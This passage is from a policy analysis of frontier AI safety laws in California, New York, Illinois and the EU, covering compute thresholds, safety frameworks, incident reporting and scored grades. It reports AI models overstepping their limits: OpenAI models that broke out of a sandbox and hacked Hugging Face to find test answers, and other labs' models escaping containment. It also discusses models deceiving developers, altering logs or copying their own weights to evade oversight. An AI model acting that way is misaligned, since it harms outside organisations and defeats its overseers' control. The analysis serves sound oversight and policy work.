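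Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, is another way for a model to stay below the threshold. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models, but the final act does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A distilled model could inherit much of a frontier model's knowledge of biology or hacking and still fall outside the law because its own training was below the threshold.

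Developers can also use compute when a model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. None of the thresholds count this compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that samples and reasons at length. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but a hundredfold difference would take a model from above the state threshold to well below the EU one. Giving millions of users extra reasoning time is expensive, but a small group planning one attack might need only a few good answers.

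These gaps are more serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall them after release. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below both thresholds. The laws do not exempt open-weight models above the thresholds. The EU excuses some free and open-source models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

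### Companies that are small, foreign or secretive

The $500 million limit counts only sales, so a start-up could train a frontier model with investors' money and stay below it. In the GPT-4.5 example, running 60,000 chips for 2,880 hours takes about 173 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $350 million at an assumed $2 each. A start-up that paid for such a run would be a frontier developer, but it would not have to write a safety framework and could not be fined under the main penalty clauses. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

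The EU rules cover foreign companies that place a model on the EU market, according to the text of Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. California's definitions do not mention location. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a condition that MultiState thinks may help the act survive a constitutional challenge. If a foreign laboratory posted a model's weights online, the model would probably meet that condition once someone ran it in New York, but collecting a fine from a company with no American office or assets would be much harder.

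The state laws clearly cover unreleased models, because the definitions depend on training, not release. A large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use. But the public report is due only when the company makes a model available to a third party, and access given mainly for testing does not count.

The EU's position on internal use is less certain. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helps its developer with research might therefore escape the duties until release. That gap is significant if the research is on the next generation of models, where a loss of control might go unnoticed for longest. Once the developer releases the model, its earlier development also counts as part of its lifecycle. Ansari cites Matteo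 Pistillo's finding that the act covers internally used AI systems with only narrow exceptions, and adds that how to apply the duties to them has yet to be worked out.

### Why lawmakers use compute, and what could replace it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives practical reasons for using training compute. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable one at present. Using compute also lets developers know in advance which duties will apply. California's legislature used it to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

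Commentators disagree about how much the rules should rely on compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes work by Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In Ansari's survey of the debate, Watson wants a weighted test that includes other sources of capability. Pistillo and colleagues would keep thresholds but add capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues defend thresholds in the most technical detail and offer a method for measuring and updating them, but they leave open how to handle run-time compute. Ansari would keep thresholds as an initial screen and add controls on how people run models.

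Using a compute threshold to trigger testing, and letting regulators designate capable models that fall below it, works better than relying on a capability test alone. The EU has roughly this arrangement, though it depends on the Commission noticing such models in time. A pure capability test would address the actual danger, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and the most dangerous period may begin during training. The company would also usually run the tests itself, and it would have a reason not to test thoroughly.

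The rules could also apply according to company size, which the states already use for their heavier duties. In New York, a revenue threshold replaced the original bill's test of computing costs. A threshold based on AI spending would cover well-funded start-ups with too little revenue to qualify, and would not depend on whether a particular model had passed a threshold of its own. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make.

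California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance if the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify this. Those criteria favour compute and revenue over capability tests. The department can only recommend changes, while the European Commission must itself adjust the EU threshold when technology requires it.

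### Coverage grades

The grades below apply to the main duties on covered developers, such as planning for catastrophic risk and reporting incidents. All four laws get a central grade of 2 because each binds most frontier developers but leaves gaps.

| Law | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
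| EU AI Act | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The low grade for the states assumes that efficient training will keep several leading models below 10^26 operations and that well-funded companies with little revenue will join the frontier. The high grade for California and Illinois assumes that every frontier company exceeds both the compute and revenue thresholds. It applies only to clauses that cover internal use. New York cannot reach 3 because its act does not cover models that a company trains and uses entirely in another state. The EU's lower compute threshold and its power to designate models keep its low grade at 2, and its high grade depends on a broad reading of internal use.

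These grades describe the laws as written, regardless of when they take effect. Some EU duties are already in force, but models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most of the strongest models came out after the 2025 date, so the delay does not apply to them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to document which of their models the rules already cover.

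## Must developers plan for catastrophe, and must they keep to the plan?

In California, New York and Illinois, the main duty of a large frontier developer is to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. In the opening findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, the California legislature noted that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that some of them did not report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. Under these laws, a developer that ignores its published precautions breaks the law as well as risking bad press.

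The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk, regardless of what they have promised. A written framework is one way to show that they have done so.

### What the plan must contain

A framework under SB 53 must cover ten topics. Six of them bear most directly on whether a catastrophe happens, and two of those, on mitigations, fit together:

- **Thresholds.** How the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.
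- **Mitigations.** What the company does about a model that may pose such a risk, and how it reviews those measures before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company.
- **Security.** How it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering by outsiders or staff. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.
- **Internal use.** How it manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.
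- **Incidents.** How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

The other four topics are the use of recognised standards, the role of outside assessors, the rules for updating the framework, and the internal governance for carrying it out.

For example, a company might set a threshold at a model being able to guide someone with an undergraduate biology degree through making a pathogen. The company would test each new model for that ability and, if the model had it, apply measures such as filtering dangerous answers or restricting access to vetted customers. None of the three states prescribes a threshold, a mitigation or the point at which a company must stop.

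New York and Illinois copied the ten topics, but New York changed the wording. California and Illinois require a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats New York's and California's frameworks as identical, but the extra words could matter in court. For example, "we weigh biological risks before release" describes an approach, but hardly in detail. New York's new office could also use its rule-making power to specify how much detail is enough.

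Of the three framework duties, only California's is in force so far.

### A duty to follow one's own document

Suppose company A's framework bars the release of any model above its biology threshold until two outside teams have tried and failed to break the safeguards. If the company releases such a model after hearing from only one team, it has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Company B's framework promises only to "consider outside testing where appropriate". If company B releases an equally capable model with no outside testing, it has probably complied.

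The strictness of the duty therefore depends on how the company drafted its plan, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to prefer company B's sentence. The laws require a framework to address certain topics, and one that left out internal use altogether would not comply, but they set almost no minimum for how demanding the framework must be on each topic.

Under an outside standard, a court would judge both companies by the same test. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained such a standard. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill prohibited releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Company B could have broken that rule while fully following its own framework. The amended act has no such ban.

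California made a similar choice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 dropped requirements in SB 1047, its vetoed predecessor, that developers be able to shut a model down completely and have safety protocols and cybersecurity in place before training began. Critics called the shutdown rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Requiring cybersecurity before training would have covered the months when a model first becomes worth stealing. SB 53 requires large developers to describe and follow their own security practices for unreleased weights, but sets no minimum standard for them.

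### What a company may change, and when

A large developer can strengthen or weaken its framework at any time. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the laws set no standard for the justification.

The 30 days mean that a company could loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and publish the explanation three weeks later. A court might decide that the published version binds the company until it posts a new one, but none of the three acts settles this. The report that the company must publish when it releases a model may reveal the change sooner, but it only has to summarise how the company followed its framework.

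In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, found that several companies had weakened their pledges to pause. The state laws allow this as long as the company publishes the new text and gives a reason. They are therefore much better at preventing companies from secretly breaking their pledges than from openly weakening them. Publishing the change still puts some pressure on a company, because employees, customers and journalists can compare the two versions. That pressure is weaker when several competitors are weakening their pledges at once, which is when a binding rule would be most useful.

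Companies may also black out parts of a framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore check a company's conduct against the removed passages too.

### The report before release

All frontier developers, large or small, must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Most of the required contents have little to do with catastrophe: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps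 taken to follow the framework.

A company can put all of this in its system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model to describe its tests and limitations. Illinois also requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should help researchers compare companies' claims.

The report doesn't give the government a chance to act before release, because a company can publish it when it releases the model and nobody in government has to read it first. A report that describes a serious danger need not delay the launch if the company's framework allows it. The summaries also depend on which assessments the company chose to make. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirements to disclose testing.

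Requiring a large developer to publish the results of its risk assessments probably has its main effect on the company's own preparations, because staff who want to do the assessments properly have a better argument for time and computing power. Publication also produces a claim that others can later check and to which the ban on false statements can apply.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

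Because a model can do harm before its release, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The three state laws require no other regular reports about models that the public cannot yet use.

In California, a company can choose a different reporting schedule if it is reasonable and the company informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York requires its office to agree to the schedule. The Illinois General Assembly's text also refers to the agency's agreement, though less clearly. A yearly schedule would be a serious weakness, since a company could train and use several generations of a model between reports.

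The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that made none in a given quarter would have nothing to send. The company decides how often to do assessments, but it could not avoid them forever, because its framework has to explain how it assesses internal use and it has to follow that framework.

The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records laws, which may encourage companies to be frank. Confidentiality is less of a problem if the officials who receive the summaries can pass them to someone with the power to act. New York's office may send them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The corresponding clause in California's SB 53 covers incident reports and reports from employees but does not mention internal-use summaries. California's emergency office might still find a lawful way to share an alarming summary, but the act does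 not clearly authorize it.

### The ban on false statements

A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their framework. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

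A company would breach the ban if it announced that its new model gives no meaningful help with nerve agents when its own testers had reported the opposite, unless it had reasonable grounds to reject their conclusion. The exception would probably protect a company that honestly relied on a test that later proved too weak. This is sensible because developers often cannot be sure what a model can do, and a stricter rule would punish them for sharing early results. But the exception also gives a dishonest company a defence that is hard to disprove without its internal messages.

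The ban on false claims also covers small frontier developers, although the main fines apply only to large ones. The ban does not require companies to publish anything, so on its own it might lead them to publish less and make fewer specific claims, to lower their risk of making a false one. The duties to publish a framework and a transparency report limit how much they can withhold.

In Illinois, the transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false-statement ban appear to start on 1 January 2027, a year before the framework duty.

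### The EU duty to reduce the risk

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Its text, as given in Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, contains four duties. Providers must:

- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
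- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

A provider could fully follow its own plan and still breach Article 55 because the plan was too weak. That is the main legal difference from the state laws. But "adequate" and "mitigate" are broad, and the article does not specify how much risk may remain. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice gives more detail on what these terms require.

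AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomed the chapter for turning the Act's general requirements into concrete standards, and predicted that it would push the leading companies towards safer practices. The chapter's text, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains ten commitments. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the chapter must take these steps:

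1. Adopt a framework at least two weeks before release, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission about the model. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of its approval.
2. Identify the systemic risks, including the four that the Code requires every signatory to consider.
3. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how the harm could unfold, and estimating its probability and severity.
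4. Compare the results with the levels of risk that the framework treats as acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do.
5. If the risk is too high, hold the model back or restrict access, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.
6. Give the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to go ahead. It must describe the evaluations and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant one.

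The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version immediately and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith.

Under the fifth step, a signatory may proceed with development, release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. This amounts to a promise to pause, which no state law contains. Because the promise covers development, a company that discovered during training that a model was escaping its controls could not keep training and leave the problem to be fixed before release.

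After release, the company must monitor how people use the model and give independent evaluators free access to it, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. It can skip the evaluators for a model it has shown to be no riskier than one it has already assessed. It must reassess its framework at least every 12 months. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the later commitments, adds that the company must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. If the company changes a released model in a way that undermines its original justification, it must finish a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. If the risks become unacceptable, it must take whatever action is necessary, which may include a recall.

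### How much freedom the Code leaves

The company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but the Code restricts how it does so. For the four risks that every signatory must consider, the company must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. It must then explain to the AI Office why staying within those tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It may revise the framework, but it must record the changes and keep the document at least at the state of the art, which makes an outright weakening harder to defend than it would be in California.

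Under the Code's security commitment, the company chooses which attackers it will defend against, but the list must include disloyal insiders and capable criminals. The Code describes the criminals as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, with no prior access to the company. Its definition of insiders includes AI models that try to copy their own weights. The company must defend against foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more, only if it expects them to attack. This is a significant gap for a company whose models a hostile state would like to steal, though such a company would struggle to argue that it expected no attack.

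The security commitment also stops applying once a model is less capable than one that anybody can download. Guarding the weaker model would do little to keep its capabilities from criminals. The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, so a company's older models could lose this protection fairly soon. Article 55 itself, however, contains no such exemption.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, publication is the central duty, and the only more detailed information the state automatically receives is incident reports and the summaries on internal use. The EU arrangement is better suited to handling dangerous technical detail, but it relies on officials having the time and skill to read what they receive. The experts who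 led the drafting of the chapter asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, out of 200 working on the Act as a whole.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. Many of the signatories have probably never trained a model large enough for the Safety and Security chapter to apply. The drafters assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

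A provider that has not signed the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" with Article 55, which the Commission then assesses. Meta, for instance, could use different tests and safeguards, but would have to persuade the Commission that they were sufficient, without the legal certainty that the Commission offers to signatories. Even for signatories, the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. European technical standards may eventually replace the Code as the usual way to comply.

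A company can write one framework for both the EU and California. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote a sample framework and marked which parts came from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. The sample suggests that the laws may reinforce each other. If a company includes the EU's stricter commitments in the framework it publishes in California, it must follow them there too, and a lapse could expose it to enforcement in both places. It can avoid this by publishing in California a separate framework with fewer commitments.

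### Should companies write their own rules?

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* gives the main argument for the state approach. AI changes so quickly that a detailed statute could lock in bad practices, while waiting for better evidence could leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Governments then check the claims, and legislators learn what a stricter law should contain. If a statute had prescribed particular safety tests in 2024, developers might now have to run tests that reveal nothing because every new model passes them or every new model fails them.

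The argument against this design is that the company sets the standard it is judged by. Without independent checks, the state approach would rely mostly on trusting the company. New York's original ban on unreasonable risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, would have taken the final judgment away from the company. *Trust but Verify* accepts part of the objection, arguing that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

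The speed of the technology is a good reason to let companies choose and update their methods, but a much weaker reason to let them choose how much danger the public should accept. The best way to test a model for bioweapons knowledge may change every few months, but the number of deaths a society will tolerate does not. A law could set that number and let companies choose how to test their models.

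Nobody can yet measure the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to compare it with a legal limit. The Code lets companies express their estimates as a word such as "moderate", because they may have nothing more precise. For now, the best available design seems to be the EU's, in which companies write measurable thresholds and a regulator can reject them. It is stronger than the state design even when the company's plan is identical, because someone outside the company can find the plan inadequate.

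### Grades

The table gives the framework clauses a direct pathway because a framework that a company follows can itself prevent harm, for example by keeping a dangerous model off the market. The company's freedom to write a weak framework lowers the demand grade to 2, and lowering the pathway too would count the same weakness twice. A sceptic could say that a plan with nothing useful in it prevents nothing unless the company chooses to do more, so the low scores for these clauses use an indirect pathway. For California, the central calculation is 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 8. The fourth root of 8 is 1.68, and 1.68 ÷ 3 = 0.56.

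| Clause | Pathway | Coverage | Demand | Checkability | Sanction | Score as written (range) | Score today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, California | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.56 (0.24–0.74) | 0.56 |
| Framework, New York | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.56 (0.24–0.67) | 0 |
| Framework, Illinois | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.74 (0.28–0.82) | 0 |
| Transparency report, California | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.28 (0.20–0.31) | 0.28 |
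| Internal-use summary, California | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 (0.20–0.31) | 0.24 |
| False-statement ban, California | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 (0.26–0.41) | 0.31 |
| EU duties to assess, mitigate and secure | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.82 (0.74–1.00) | 0.82 |

The Illinois framework scores higher than the other two because, starting in 2028, independent auditors must check whether the company complies. The low score is based on the assumption that auditors the company selects and pays will find no more than an official asking for documents would.

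The transparency report, the internal-use summary and the false-statement ban are indirect, because somebody has to use the information before it reduces risk. Anyone can see that a transparency report is missing, but only insiders know whether it omits a worrying result, so its checkability is 2, with a range of 1 to 3. New York's versions of the three clauses have the same central grades as California's and will score the same from January 2027. Illinois's versions will also score the same until audits begin, when they would rise to 0.31 for the report and the summary and 0.41 for the ban.

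The EU grade for demand is the most debatable in the table. It is 3 because the Commission, not the provider, makes the final decision on whether measures are adequate. The low score uses a 2, on the view that companies that set their own risk tiers are mostly following their own rules. The sanction grade is 3 because, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, the Commission can now use enforcement measures such as model recalls. The top of the range, 1.00, requires a broad reading of the rules on internal use and an AI Office that tests models in practice, and would mean only that the clause had reached the highest grade on every scale.

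## Which incidents must be reported, and did the July 2026 breach qualify?

The three American states require companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the government, and the EU requires them to report "serious incidents". According to the findings in the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, prompt reports let the government notice when models develop capabilities that may threaten the public.

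In July 2026, OpenAI models left their internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had ordered the attack. California was the only state with a reporting duty in force, and that duty probably did not apply to the breach.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois share one definition. The California text, which the online legal library CounselStack reproduces, lists four kinds of incident:

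- **Stolen or altered weights.** Somebody accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception of the developer.** A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". An evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour does not count.

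Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a company must report before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to tell California. It also would not have to report a model that ran outside its control on rented servers for a month without hurting anyone, unless the model had deceived the developer. Officials could do the most good in these cases, because they could still warn likely targets.

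A single broken arm would be enough to make a theft of weights reportable. Property damage counts for much less. If a model escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of a bank's records without injuring anyone, the loss-of-control clause would not apply, and the catastrophic-harm clause probably would not either, because the damage would be below $1 billion.

According to the online post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, amendments made shortly before the bill passed limited the clauses on weights and loss of control to events that cause death or bodily injury.

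The definition also covers only a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model that escapes partway through training, at 5 × 10^25 operations, is arguably not yet a frontier model, so its escape would not be reportable, whatever the model did.

### Deadlines, contents and readers

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
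| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| First yearly summary due | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

In all three states, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer that lost control of a model and expected it to hurt someone the next day might therefore have no duty under these acts to report it beforehand, unless the deception clause applied.

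The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the RAISE Act's 72-hour reporting deadline as an improvement on California's 15 days. New York's rule on when the clock starts may matter as much. In California, a company could spend weeks investigating and argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident. In New York and Illinois, the clock starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The shorter deadline still helps only with events that meet the law's definition of an incident.

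A report can be very short. Under the California reporting section, also on CounselStack, the state's form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The New York form asks for the same things, and Illinois requires the first three in every report. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but it does not have to do so, explain the cause, or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat.

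Officials must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. In California and Illinois, the agency or the attorney general may pass developers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's office may send them to any government body. None of the three acts requires officials to share a report or warn a company that a model has attacked it.

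The public does not see the reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws. It may learn something from the agencies' yearly summaries to the governor and legislature, but these contain only anonymised totals. There are so few frontier developers that an agency may have to leave out nearly everything of interest to keep a company anonymous.

The agencies may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state duty, as Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains for California. The federal rule need not require companies to send the state anything. Only New York requires companies that use this option to send it copies of their federal reports.

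### The EU's duty and timetable

Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents to also cover possible corrective measures. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Like most of the state definition, this one requires harm to have happened, but the harm can be much smaller and need not be physical.

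The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets deadlines for signatories to report incidents. Each deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event is enough to require a report.

| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of weights | 5 days |
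| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause.

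The Code's line on cybersecurity breaches goes beyond the Act's definition of a serious incident because it does not require injury or damage. A signatory whose model weights were stolen would have five days to tell the AI Office, even if the thief had done nothing with them. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that a theft without further harm is not a serious incident under the Act.

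### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, including the already released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with the filters that normally block such behaviour switched off. It had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, but they got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

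Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody was injured, and the financial loss appears to have been limited. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* classed the event as an AI incident with actual harm. That entry comes from a monitor that uses AI to generate its labels and does not represent the OECD's official views. California, however, said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

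The law contradicts both reasons KQED gave for this result. KQED reported that developers have to tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but the deception clause requires no harm. KQED also reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

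A better explanation is that the breach probably fails the deception clause's other conditions. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI analyze the clause and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. For the clause to apply, three conditions must all hold.

**Deception of the developer.** The models plainly got around OpenAI's controls, since the sandbox was one of them, but it is less clear that they used deception. Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and that public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Deceiving Hugging Face would not count, because the clause covers only techniques used "against the frontier developer". To meet this condition, a model would have to do something like quietly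 alter a log file, rather than openly break out of its sandbox.

The conduct must occur **outside an evaluation designed to elicit it**. The breach occurred during an evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, because the test was meant to measure performance on a set hacking task in a controlled environment. As far as they know, it was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the filters off is designed to elicit the evasion of security controls in general, but that reading would stretch the exclusion a long way. KQED describes an earlier test that is a clearer case for exclusion. A researcher challenged a version of Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system, and the model did so, then went further than the researcher had asked. The escape would fall within the exclusion, but the further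 steps might not.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. The breach caused no physical injury and limited financial harm, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. More autonomous hacking ability does raise the risk, but so do most improvements in a model. There is a reasonable argument that the breach did meet the condition. The definition of catastrophic risk lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control, and the breach appears to have involved both, though not on the scale the definition requires. In *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Kahn and Forlini quote Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, calling the breach clear evidence that society does not yet know how to build such agents fully safely.

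The act also does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. A company that had already concluded that its model could escape and attack others could argue that an actual escape demonstrated no increase. If that argument succeeded, a company that had foreseen the danger would have a weaker duty to report than one that had not.

Because all three conditions must hold, moderate doubt about each can make a duty to report unlikely. Suppose a lawyer put the chance of meeting the deception condition at 50%, the evaluation condition at 80% and the risk condition at 40%. If these judgments were independent, the chance of a duty to report would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 16%. The numbers are only illustrative, but a company's lawyer could reasonably advise against reporting.

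Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that determining whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, requires an investigation, which the incident report is supposed to prompt. In practice the company decides whether the clause applies, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn that the clause might have applied.

In addition, the duty would apply only if at least one of the models was trained with more than 10^26 operations, which outsiders can't check.

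### Anthropic, Meta and the EU inquiry

The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, it disclosed that another unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted material on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after the Hugging Face breach became public, and none of these events triggered California's law. All three companies disclosed the incidents voluntarily.

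Nobody outside the companies knows how many other escapes there have been. KQED noted in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't, so a voluntary system also penalises openness.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. One question in the inquiry is whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

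The answer may differ between OpenAI's two models. GPT-5.6 Sol had been widely available since 9 July, so if it was on the EU market, OpenAI already had duties for it. Switching off filters that run alongside a model would not obviously make it a different model. The unreleased model is less clearly covered by the Act, because a test of hacking ability does not closely resemble the internal uses that the Commission treats as placing a model on the market.

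If the Act does apply, the Code's wording fits the breach much better than California's does. The Code, which OpenAI signed, requires companies to report cyberattacks within five days, whether or not they have found any deception. OpenAI could still argue that the breach caused none of the harms in the Act's definition, though "serious harm to property" leaves some room for dispute. The duty to report already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking it.

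### Attempts to change California's law

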